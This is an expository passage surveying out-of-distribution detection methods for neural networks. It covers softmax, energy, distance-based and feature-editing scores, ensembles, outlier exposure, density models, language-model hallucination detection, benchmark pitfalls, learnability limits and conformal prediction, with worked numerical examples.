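The simplest score is the softmax confidence, often called the maximum softmax probability. Training raises the probability of the correct class on training images, and nothing in the loss does this for unfamiliar ones, so familiar images tend to score higher. The score can separate the two even when confidence on unfamiliar inputs is far too high. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) gave random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network's average confidence on the noise was 91%, but the AUROC was still 90% because the network was usually even more confident on real digits.

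Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced a modified version called ODIN. It divides the logits by a large temperature T, such as 1,000, before applying softmax. For K classes and a large T, the resulting confidence is approximately

S(x; T) ≈ (1/K) · [1 + (top logit − average logit) / T]

The score therefore depends on how far the top logit is above the average, whereas ordinary confidence depends mostly on its gap to the next-highest logits. The two can therefore rank inputs differently. Ordinary confidence is 95.0% for logits of (6, 3, 0) and 96.5% for (4, 0, 0). At T = 1,000, the first input has the higher score, 33.43% against 33.42%, and this tiny difference is enough because a detector needs only the order of the scores.

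ODIN also changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the confidence:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ln S(x; T))

Here ε is the size of the change, and the gradient ∇ₓ shows how the score responds to each pixel. Liang and colleagues found that the change can raise confidence more on ID images than on OOD ones, which widens the gap between them. The detector scores the altered image, while the network classifies the original. The researchers chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each OOD test set. A developer facing unknown inputs would not have such images, though the researchers report that the choice of OOD images made little difference.

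Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Logits of (10, 6, 6) and (4, 0, 0) both give a confidence of 0.96. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this level, the negative of a quantity called the energy:

−E(x) = ln[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

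It is 10.04 for the first set of logits and 4.04 for the second. Its exact relation to softmax confidence is

−E(x) = top logit − ln(softmax confidence)

A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave nearly the same confidence for a CIFAR-10 photograph (1.00) as for an image of a house number (0.99), but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

Training tends to give familiar images a higher score, which here is the negative energy. A gradient step raises the logit of the correct class in proportion to one minus its probability and lowers each other logit in proportion to that class's probability. If the correct class is already the most probable, a small step of this kind on the logits cannot lower the negative energy and usually raises it.

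Liu and colleagues also interpret the energy as a measure of how common an input is. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) explains that if the probability density of x is proportional to exp(−E(x)), then −E(x) equals ln p(x) plus a constant, which does not affect the ranking. But ordinary training does not make this assumption true. The loss depends only on differences between logits, so two networks can give every image the same class probabilities and still rank the images differently by energy. The score works to the extent that training happens to raise the logits mainly on familiar inputs.

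### Distances between features

Another group of detectors compares an input's features with those of the training examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around these averages. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

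S(x) = max over classes c of −(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where h is the feature vector of x. This distance takes account of how much each feature normally varies. If one feature has a standard deviation of 3 and another has 1, and they are uncorrelated, a shift of 3 in the first adds 1 to the squared distance, while the same shift in the second adds 9.

The justification for the Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Bayes' rule then gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. The term hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where h is the feature vector and Σ is the shared covariance, appears in the formula for every class and cancels out. This term grows as the features move away from zero in any direction, so softmax loses information about distance that the Mahalanobis score retains.

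A softmax classifier can also fit features that don't follow a bell curve, so using one doesn't show that they do. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the features of each class statistically and rejected the hypothesis that they follow a bell curve. With enough examples, such a test rejects the hypothesis even when the deviations are harmless, so the result alone doesn't show that Mahalanobis distance is a bad score. But the score does fail for some shapes. For example, if the features of a class formed a ring, their average would lie in the empty middle, and the score would rate an input there as perfectly familiar.

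Sun and colleagues avoid assuming a shape by measuring the distance to actual training examples. They divide each feature vector by its length, giving z = h/‖h‖, and find the k-th nearest training example:

S(x) = −‖z − z_(k)‖

In a region with many training examples, the k-th nearest example is close, so this distance is a rough measure of local density. In the middle of the ring, every example is far away and the detector rejects the input. (This assumes the examples still form a ring after rescaling to length 1, which is possible in three or more dimensions.) The researchers used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. They found that without rescaling, the method worked poorly on a standard classifier's features. But rescaling has a drawback in principle, because two inputs whose features point the same way get the same score even if one vector is ten times as long.

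The nearest-neighbour method must store features for the whole reference set, while the Mahalanobis method stores only the averages and one matrix. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise. It divides the training examples of each class into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of every monitored quantity in each cluster, so that each cluster's ranges form a box. One of its scores counts how many of a new input's values fall outside each box of the predicted class and takes the lowest count. Several small boxes could cover training examples arranged in a ring and leave the middle empty.

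The choice of layer also matters. Late layers mainly distinguish the training classes, so they may discard signs that an image is unusual in other ways. Lee and colleagues therefore combine scores from several layers, and Yahiaoui and colleagues include values from many layers in each box.

### Editing the features before scoring

Some detectors change the features and then compute an output score, usually the energy. *ReAct*, by Sun, Guo and Li (2021), limits every feature to a maximum value c:

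h′_j = min(h_j, c)

The researchers found that out-of-distribution (OOD) images produced extremely high values in a few units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Suppose a logit is the sum of four features. An in-distribution (ID) image with features (1, 1, 1, 1) and an OOD image with features (4, 0, 0, 0) both have a logit of 4. Capping each feature at c = 1 leaves the first logit at 4 and lowers the second to 1. The researchers usually set c so that 90% of feature values on ID images lie below it.

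ASH, introduced by Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, does almost the opposite. It sets most of an input's features to zero and keeps the largest. One version leaves these unchanged, another replaces them all with the same value, and a third multiplies them by

exp(sum of all features / sum of the features kept)

If the features are (4, 3, 2, 1) and the top two are kept, the factor is exp(10/7), about 4.2, and the new features are about (16.7, 12.5, 0, 0). The factor is larger when the features are more even. For four equal features, it is exp(2), about 7.4.

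This raises the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images only if ID features are more even than OOD features. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) analyses the method under assumptions that imply this condition, and concludes that the multiplication helps but setting features to zero hurts. Its method, SCALE, therefore multiplies all the features without removing any.

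In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) checked the assumption on four standard combinations of network and training data, and it failed on three. The formula also fails in networks whose features can be negative, as in many recent designs. For example, the features (3, 1, −1, −4) sum to −1 and the top two sum to 4, so the factor is exp(−0.25), or 0.78, and the method shrinks the features it was supposed to amplify.

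An alternative, ranked activation shift (RAS), keeps only the order of the features. It sorts the features of each ID image from largest to smallest and averages the results into a reference list. It then gives the largest feature of a new input the first value in the list, the second-largest the second value, and so on. With a reference list of (3, 2, 1), an input with features (0.5, 9, 2) becomes (1, 3, 2). Every input ends up with the same set of values, so the score depends only on which units are most active, and features of unusual size can no longer raise it.

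The experiments also cast doubt on whether ReAct's explanation applies generally. OOD images had higher top features than ID images in the ImageNet network, as ReAct assumes, but lower ones in the CIFAR-10 network. Raising features that were too low and lowering those that were too high each helped in most settings. Guglielmo and Masana attribute the improvement mainly to a narrower spread of scores within each group, since the average scores of ID and OOD images did not move further apart.

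### Disagreement among several networks

Networks that do equally well on familiar inputs often behave differently when the inputs shift, as D'Amour and colleagues found with copies of ResNet-50. An ensemble uses these differences as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend about five networks, each trained on all the data with different random initial weights and a different order of examples. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their probabilities.

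Suppose two networks classify the same image. One gives "cat" a probability of 99%, and the other gives "dog" 99%. The average is 50% for each, so confidence falls even though neither network was uncertain. The average would also be 50% for an ambiguous picture on which both networks gave 50%. A separate measure of disagreement distinguishes the two cases:

disagreement = sum over networks m of KL(p_m ‖ p̄)

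where p_m is the prediction of network m, p̄ is the average, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is about 1.27 in the first case and zero in the second. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which sorts real astronomical detections from false ones, uses the standard deviation of the networks' probabilities instead.

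Monte Carlo dropout, a method that needs less compute, runs one network several times with different units randomly switched off each time. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on digits and tested them on letters, dropout still gave very confident answers to some letters, while the ensemble's uncertainty rose much faster as they added networks. Training each network on a random resample of the data made the ensemble worse, perhaps because each resample contained only about 63% of the distinct examples.

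The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Ensembles in general can miss unfamiliar inputs this way, because their networks disagree only when they have learned rules that give different answers. If every network learned to identify cows by the grass around them, they would all label a horse in a meadow a cow.

### Training with known outliers

A developer who can retrain the network can also show it examples of inputs to reject. Hein and colleagues did this with noise, but Hendrycks and colleagues use large collections of real images or text, a method they call outlier exposure. For a classifier with K classes, the loss is

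average over ID examples of −ln p(correct class) + λ · average over outliers of −(1/K) · [ln p(class 1) + … + ln p(class K)]

The second part is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, the minimum is 2.30. An outlier that gets 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others adds 4.15. The constant λ sets how much the outliers count. The researchers used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

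The aim is to catch kinds of outlier that were not in the collection. Training with diverse real images achieved this. For example, a network trained on house numbers got better at detecting emojis as outliers after exposure to ordinary photographs. Distorted, noisy images did not work, because the network quickly memorised the noise pattern. The variety of outliers mattered more than the number of images, and a sample of 50,000 images worked almost as well as a collection of 80 million. In tests on CIFAR-10, detection improved as the number of outlier classes rose from 10 to 30, but adding more classes helped little.

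The outliers can also differ too obviously from the training data. Detection was weaker when Hendrycks and colleagues did not first process the outlier text to resemble the training text. They suggest that the network then finds an easy cue that separates the two collections, which would be a shortcut in the detector itself. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) adds that the method works poorly when the familiar data are very diverse or the anomalies are subtle. For example, random photographs helped little in finding defects in manufactured products.

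Outlier exposure also works with other scores. Liu and colleagues train the energy directly, with a penalty on ID images whose energy is above one limit and on outliers whose energy is below another:

penalty = average over ID examples of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + average over outliers of max(0, m_out − E(x))²

Unlike the ordinary loss, this one depends on the overall level of the logits, so the earlier objection that training leaves the energy partly undetermined no longer applies.

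### Why a model of the inputs can prefer the wrong images

A more direct approach is to model the inputs themselves. A density model learns p(x), the probability density of each possible input, and the detector rejects inputs with low density. Such a model seems the natural choice for detection, though *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with showing that detection does not require one.

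A generative model can give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones. PixelCNN++ predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and multiplying the probabilities of all the pixels gives the density of the whole image. Hendrycks and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 photographs and used it to detect images of house numbers. The AUROC was 15.8%, compared with 50% for guessing, so a random house number received a higher density than a random CIFAR-10 photograph about 84% of the time. Nalisnick and colleagues had reported the same problem in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), and it affects several types of generative model. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC to 75.8% but did not fully solve the problem.

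Nalisnick and colleagues pointed to the spread of pixel values. House-number images have an average similar to that of CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around it. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a small colour training image follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and a model fits this distribution perfectly. The model then assigns a far higher density to images with the same mean but half the variance. Their log density is higher by 0.25 per value on average, or 768 in total.

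In the same model, an image with every value at 0 has the highest density, although the model would practically never generate one. Almost all generated images lie about 55 units away from it, since √3,072 ≈ 55.4. The density is much lower at that distance, but the region is so much larger that it contains nearly all the probability. An input can therefore have high density without being typical, and some later detectors also reject inputs whose density is unusually high.

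Other researchers have blamed what the density measures. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues argued in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) that simple images get high densities because their pixels are easy to predict. They correct for this using the size of the image after ordinary compression. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Ren, Liu and colleagues attributed the problem to backgrounds, which can dominate the total. They train a second model on randomly altered inputs, so that it learns mainly background patterns, and score each input by

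ln p(x) − ln p_background(x)

These explanations are compatible. A smooth background has little variation, is easy to predict and compresses well.

### A density model that guarantees low confidence far away

Density models can also correct the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from their training data. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, call their method certified certain uncertainty (CCU). It combines the classifier's probabilities with two densities, one for the training data and one for a broad collection of outliers:

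p(class k | x) = [p_net(class k | x) · p_in(x) + (1/K) · p_out(x)] / [p_in(x) + p_out(x)]

The result is close to the classifier's own output when p_in is much larger than p_out, and gives every class a probability of about 1/K when p_out is much larger. The combination changes how confident the prediction is, but never which class ranks first.

Each density is a sum of 100 bell curves, which is a cruder model than PixelCNN++, but its behaviour far from the training data is easy to calculate. The theorem requires every bell curve in p_out to be wider than every one in p_in. A narrow bell curve falls faster than a wide one, so p_in/p_out shrinks towards zero with distance, and all the class probabilities approach 1/K even if the classifier itself becomes 100% confident.

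Consider an example with ten classes and ten-dimensional inputs, where the densities of the training data and the outliers are bell curves with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 2, respectively. If the classifier is 100% confident everywhere, the combined confidence is 96% at a distance of 3.2 from the centre, where a typical training input lies. It falls to 17% at 5 and 10.1% at 6.

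Meinke and Hein also derive an upper limit on confidence for a whole region around a given input. Within that region, the kind of search that found overconfident predictions near noise images cannot succeed. Neither guarantee covers a near-OOD image where p_in is still the larger density. The combined model is almost as confident there as the original classifier.

### Detection in language models

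A language model has no fixed list of classes. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far, so it is already a density model for text. The obvious score is the average log probability per token:

S(text) = (1/n) · [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2 | token 1) + … + ln p(token n | earlier tokens)]

Hendrycks and colleagues used the equivalent measure, in bits per word or per character, with models trained on newspaper text. Outlier exposure raised the average AUROC of their word-level model from 81% to 99%. As with image densities, simple inputs score as more familiar. A sentence repeated many times is easy to predict, however strange the request. The score also measures only how familiar the wording is, so it can miss a question in ordinary words about something the model never learned.

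For such questions, a detector can examine the answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Another language model groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It was Paris" count as one. The detector then computes

semantic entropy = −[q_1 ln q_1 + q_2 ln q_2 + …]

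where q_i is the share of answers in group i. If nine answers out of ten mean Paris and one means Lyon, the entropy is 0.33. If all ten differ, it is 2.30. This resembles an ensemble, with repeated answers in place of separate networks, and it has a similar weakness. A model that has learned a false fact may repeat it every time, and an open question can produce varied answers even on a familiar subject.

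Language models can also learn an internal test of familiarity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, handles questions about people. They found a group of internal signals that by default lead the model to say it cannot answer, and other signals that respond to familiar names and suppress this default. The model therefore answered when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the signals for familiar names, the model made up an answer about Batkin.

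The same error can occur without interference, when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model lacks the fact in question.

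## How far can detectors be trusted, and what should follow an alarm?

Current detectors are fairly good at separating clearly foreign images from familiar ones, but they are weak on new classes that resemble the old ones. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested 18 detectors on version 1.5 of the OpenOOD benchmark, using networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They also introduced PLUS, a signal that supplements an existing detector. For each class, PLUS finds 16 feature directions typical of that class. It measures how unusual an input is along the directions of its predicted class and adds the result to the detector's score at half weight.

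| Detector | Network | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 65.7% | 85.2% | 51.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | ResNet-50 | 55.4% | 85.4% | 74.1% | 63.0% |
| ASH | ResNet-50 | 78.2% | 63.3% | 95.7% | 19.5% |
| ASH with PLUS | ResNet-50 | 81.3% | 61.3% | 95.6% | 18.6% |
| ASH | Swin-T | 46.5% | 95.0% | 44.6% | 94.7% |
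| GEN with PLUS | Swin-T | 81.6% | 60.8% | 91.8% | 30.4% |

ASH, which keeps and amplifies only the largest features, was the best single far-OOD detector on ResNet-50 but did worse than guessing on Swin-T, an image transformer, probably because Swin-T's features can be negative. Adding PLUS improved near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations of detector and network that Shin and Kim tried. GEN, a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities, had the best near-OOD results in the table when combined with PLUS, but it still accepted 61% of near-OOD images.

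Suppose a classifier receives 100,000 inputs, of which 1% are near-OOD. At the usual threshold, softmax confidence on ResNet-50 raises 4,950 false alarms on the 99,000 familiar inputs and catches about 343 of the 1,000 unfamiliar ones, so only 6.5% of the alarms are real. ASH with PLUS catches 387, which raises the share of real alarms to 7.2%. If the unfamiliar inputs were far-OOD, ASH with PLUS would catch 814, but six out of seven alarms would still be false. The share of false alarms is high mostly because unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 10% of the inputs were near-OOD, 43% of the alarms from softmax confidence would be real.

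### Do detectors measure the right thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes lacks the information that detection requires. A developer wants to know whether an input comes from a different source. Feature-based detectors instead measure how far the input's features are from those of the training data, and output-based detectors measure how unsure the network is about which familiar label fits. Inputs from a different source often have distant features or uncertain labels, but training doesn't guarantee either.

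To demonstrate the problem, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A network can tell cats from vehicles by features that dogs share, such as fur, so it doesn't have to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs. The network's features for cats and dogs overlapped heavily, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

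Output-based detectors can also reject a familiar input because more than one label fits it. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network's uncertainty about them is justified. When Li and colleagues measured how well output-based detection separated these photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 60%.

Li and colleagues then estimated how much information the features contain. For each of four ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled examples of both familiar and OOD features. A real detector would not have these OOD examples, yet even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups on the harder OOD datasets. Because the oracle is linear, it can draw only a flat boundary, so a detector that can draw a curved one, such as a nearest-neighbour detector, could do better. Li and colleagues therefore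 go too far in calling the oracle's remaining error irreducible.

Part of the shortfall came from directions in the features that do not help with detection. When the researchers used OOD examples to choose which directions to keep, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. PLUS partly addresses this problem by choosing its directions using only familiar images. On ResNet-50, it raised the near-OOD AUROC of a newer Mahalanobis score from 74.7% to 78.2%, while randomly chosen directions did not help.

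Even a perfect model of the familiar data can be worse at detecting OOD inputs than a badly wrong one. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by the true density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model that wrongly places the mean far below zero gives 92.1%, because it assigns lower density to higher values. If the OOD inputs had a mean of −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 7.9%. The best score depends on where the OOD inputs lie, which cannot be learned from familiar data alone.

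Common remedies have limits too. Li and colleagues found that even with a very large network trained on web images, the oracle's error on new classes was more than 5%. Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about known outliers, improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%. Adding an "other" class worked mainly for objects similar to the examples in it. A network trained on keyboards, porcupines and an "other" class of cups and skyscrapers could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

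Detectors can still be useful without a guarantee. ASH, for example, rejected about 80% of far-OOD images on ResNet-50. The argument against them is strongest for near-OOD inputs, where the classifier may have had no reason to learn the features that matter.

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) found much worse results outside image recognition. It tested 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of materials, such as stiffness, and used groups such as nitrides or cubic crystals as the OOD data. Across 264 combinations of task, network and shift, the best detector had an average AUROC of 53.1%. Classifiers trained with OOD labels averaged only 54.3%, though they came close to 100% in a few cases.

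Yu and colleagues distinguish tasks where the features contain a signal that detectors miss from tasks where no such signal is apparent. Only better features can help with the second group. The evidence for missed signals is weaker, because it compares a classifier trained on labelled data with the average of all 15 detectors. The classifier's advantage over the best single detector falls below the researchers' own cutoff on both tasks in the first group.

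### More accurate classifiers are not always better detectors

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) found that more accurate classifiers tended to be better for detection only up to a certain accuracy. The study tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. Up to the 76.2% accuracy of standard training, detection tended to improve with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08, so detection stopped improving but barely declined.

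Accuracy itself may not cause the rise. Most of the less accurate networks had been trained on images altered to mislead them, which also changes their logits. Some methods that increase accuracy blend training images or paste parts of one into another. Krumpl and colleagues found that these methods compress the features and narrow the range of the top logits, which makes familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) similarly reports that detection gets worse when training explicitly pulls the features of each class together.

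The match between network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either one alone, while the kind of OOD data accounted for 34%. Detectors that rely on a particular pattern of feature values, such as ReAct and SCALE, did very well on the standard network but lost accuracy on many others. GRAM, an older detector that uses statistics from many layers, was more consistent. A detector's published score is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on a network trained differently. Krumpl and colleagues recommend the top benchmark methods for networks with standard training, and detectors based on distances or feature statistics for networks with heavily modified training.

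### When the benchmark is wrong

A faulty test can make a good detector look useless. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a detector for scanned documents that initially had an AUROC of 32.6%, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as OOD, but the detector correctly rated them as familiar, because memos were in both the network's training data and the detector's examples of familiar documents. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

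When a class has leaked in this way, a classifier given the OOD labels separates it almost perfectly, because the network has learned that class, while ordinary detectors do badly. In a controlled test, checking for this pattern identified 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean datasets. Balachandran then checked 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets and found the pattern in only one, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. Balachandran attributes this to the difficulty of telling the two datasets apart. Leaks of this kind therefore do not explain why near-OOD scores are generally low.

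Another problem is that standard benchmarks have mislabeled some images as OOD. Balachandran cites a 2023 study by Bitterwolf and colleagues, who found that more than half of the images in some popular OOD collections for ImageNet showed objects from ImageNet classes. Detectors lost points for correctly accepting those images. Bitterwolf and colleagues released a hand-cleaned collection, NINCO, which is now one of the two near-OOD sets in the benchmark that Shin and Kim used.

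### What familiar data can and cannot teach a detector

Better detectors and cleaner tests cannot remove every limit. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that if familiar and OOD inputs overlap, a training procedure that sees only familiar data cannot in general approach the best possible detector, however much of that data it gets.

Suppose half of all familiar inputs fall in a certain region, and so do all OOD inputs, with nothing to tell them apart there. A detector that accepts the region is wrong about every OOD input, while one that rejects it is wrong about half of the familiar ones. If a share π of all inputs is OOD, the error rates are

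accept the region: π

reject the region: (1 − π)/2

Accepting is better when π is below one third, and rejecting is better above that. We cannot learn π or the location of the OOD inputs from the familiar data, so no procedure can make the right choice in every case. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar limits for AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on π, and concludes that no detector will work in every situation.

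Even when familiar and OOD inputs never overlap, they may be so close together that no finite set of examples is enough to locate the boundary. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that a minimum gap between them makes detection learnable. If every OOD input is more than a distance τ from every possible familiar input, a detector can accept whatever lies within τ of a training example and reject everything else. This detector never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows.

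This can take an enormous number of examples. To be sure of accepting every familiar input, a developer could divide the space into cells so small that any two points in a cell are within τ of each other, and collect an example in each. With τ = 0.5, a square with sides of length 1 needs nine cells, and a ten-dimensional cube with the same sides needs about 280 million. Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, which is one reason detectors can work with far less data.

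A detector that reduces each input to a single score can also miss a new source of inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that if different inputs share the same score, a new source can produce a different mix of inputs with exactly the same distribution of scores. The detector then flags inputs from the new source no more often than it raises false alarms on the old one.

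These results rule out a universal detector, but they don't rule out a useful one for a limited purpose. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable in some cases where OOD images differ clearly from familiar ones in both class and style. A developer therefore has to specify which unfamiliar inputs a detector should catch and test it on examples of them.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

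A network can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues therefore propose judging a monitor, a program that rejects unsafe outputs, by whether it catches the network's wrong predictions. In one of their examples, an image classifier's accuracy falls from 93.7% to 80.4% when the images become moderately brighter. If the brightened images count as OOD, a perfect OOD detector rejects all of them, including the four fifths that the network gets right. It also accepts all the ordinary images that the network gets wrong.

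The researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector with two networks and 27 OOD datasets. Rejecting every OOD image is correct when the images belong to new classes, but even then, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because those errors occurred on familiar images.

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, even a perfect OOD detector can miss most of a classifier's errors. If 1,000 of 100,000 inputs come from new classes, a classifier with 93.7% accuracy on familiar inputs makes about 6,240 errors on the familiar inputs and 1,000 on the new classes. The detector would catch only the errors on new classes, which are 14% of the total.

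Krumpl and colleagues' results show how much the choice of detector depends on the goal. The table gives the AUROC for separating three pairs of groups, averaged over all 56 networks and four kinds of OOD data.

| Detector | Correctly classified and misclassified familiar images | Correctly classified familiar and OOD images | Misclassified familiar and OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
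| Nearest neighbours | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

GRAM is the best of the three at distinguishing misclassified familiar images from OOD ones, but it is useless for finding the network's mistakes on familiar images. Softmax confidence is good at finding those mistakes but poor at telling them apart from OOD images. Some of its 4,950 false alarms in the earlier example would therefore be useful, because the network had misclassified those inputs.

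In the materials data, too, unfamiliar inputs did not always produce larger errors. In 111 of Yu and colleagues' 264 settings, the network's average error was no higher on the OOD materials than on the familiar ones, so rejecting the OOD materials would not have made its predictions more accurate on average.

Guérin and colleagues' proposal gives developers a clearer target, but they still need labelled examples of the conditions the system will meet, because a monitor that catches most errors on current inputs may miss errors when the inputs change. An overall count also gives every error the same weight, although a driving system's few mistakes in unfamiliar conditions may be more dangerous than its many on ordinary roads.

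### Answering fewer inputs to make fewer errors

A system can abstain on a doubtful input and pass it to a person or a more expensive test. This lowers coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, to reduce the error rate on those it does answer. The more harm an error does relative to the burden of a review, the more often the system should abstain.

A hypothetical classifier answers 700 of 1,000 inputs with high confidence and gets 2% of them wrong. It is moderately confident on 200, with 15% wrong, and unsure on 100, with 50% wrong. After the inputs shift, the three groups contain 400, 300 and 300 inputs, with error rates of 10%, 30% and 60%.

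| Inputs answered | Coverage before | Error before | Coverage after | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 9.4% | 100% | 31.0% |
| High or moderate confidence | 90% | 4.9% | 70% | 18.6% |
| High confidence only | 70% | 2.0% | 40% | 10.0% |

Abstaining still helps after the shift, but a developer who chose the last row to keep errors at 2% now gets five times that rate. The drop in coverage from 70% to 40% is a warning the developer can see without labels, but coverage would not drop if the shift made the network confidently wrong.

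Yu and colleagues measured how well abstention worked on materials, using a scale from 0 for abstaining at random to 1 for abstaining on the worst predictions first. The detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37. This is better than expected from their AUROC scores, which were near 50%, but most of the unreliable predictions remain.

When a model abstains, a person or another system must also take over. A radiologist who spent three minutes on each of the 5,293 alarms in the first example would work for about 265 hours and find 343 unfamiliar images. Reviewers who cannot keep up may start to dismiss alarms without looking closely.

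### Why conformal guarantees weaken under shift

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single answer, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the correct one. It needs n labelled calibration examples that the network did not train on. For each, the developer computes a score of one minus the probability that the network gave to the correct class. With α as the acceptable failure rate, the cutoff is

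q = the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the n scores are sorted from lowest to highest

For a new input, the set contains every class whose probability is at least 1 − q. With 999 calibration examples and α = 10%, q is the 900th smallest score. If the new example comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places among the calibration scores, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 900. When it is, the set contains the correct label. This argument holds however bad the network is, though a bad network will produce large sets.

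The argument fails if the new example comes from a different source, because its score is no longer equally likely to take every place. A bound limits the damage:

chance that the set contains the correct label ≥ 1 − α − d

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event. If d is 0.3, a 90% guarantee falls to 60%. A developer rarely knows d, and for clearly different sources it can be close to 1, which makes the bound worthless.

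Under covariate shift, giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs can restore conformal prediction's coverage guarantee. This requires knowing how much more common each kind of input has become, and it cannot work for inputs with no counterpart in the calibration data. Under semantic shift, no prediction set can contain the correct label.

Like test accuracy, the guarantee is only an average over inputs. If 1% of inputs come from new classes, the overall chance that a set contains the correct label is still at least 89.1%, even though the chance is zero for every input from a new class.

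### Watching the alarm rate

The same 5,293 alarms may be more informative together than one by one. If all 100,000 inputs were familiar and independent, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 5,000 alarms, with a standard deviation of 69. The excess of 293 is more than four standard deviations, which is strong evidence that something has changed, even though 94% of the alarms are false.

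This works only if the developer knows the normal alarm rate precisely. If the threshold was set on 10,000 examples, the normal rate is uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points, or about 220 alarms in 100,000, which is enough to make the excess unconvincing. A rising alarm rate also does not prove that accuracy has fallen, so the next step is to label a sample of recent inputs and measure the errors directly.

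### Restricting where a system operates

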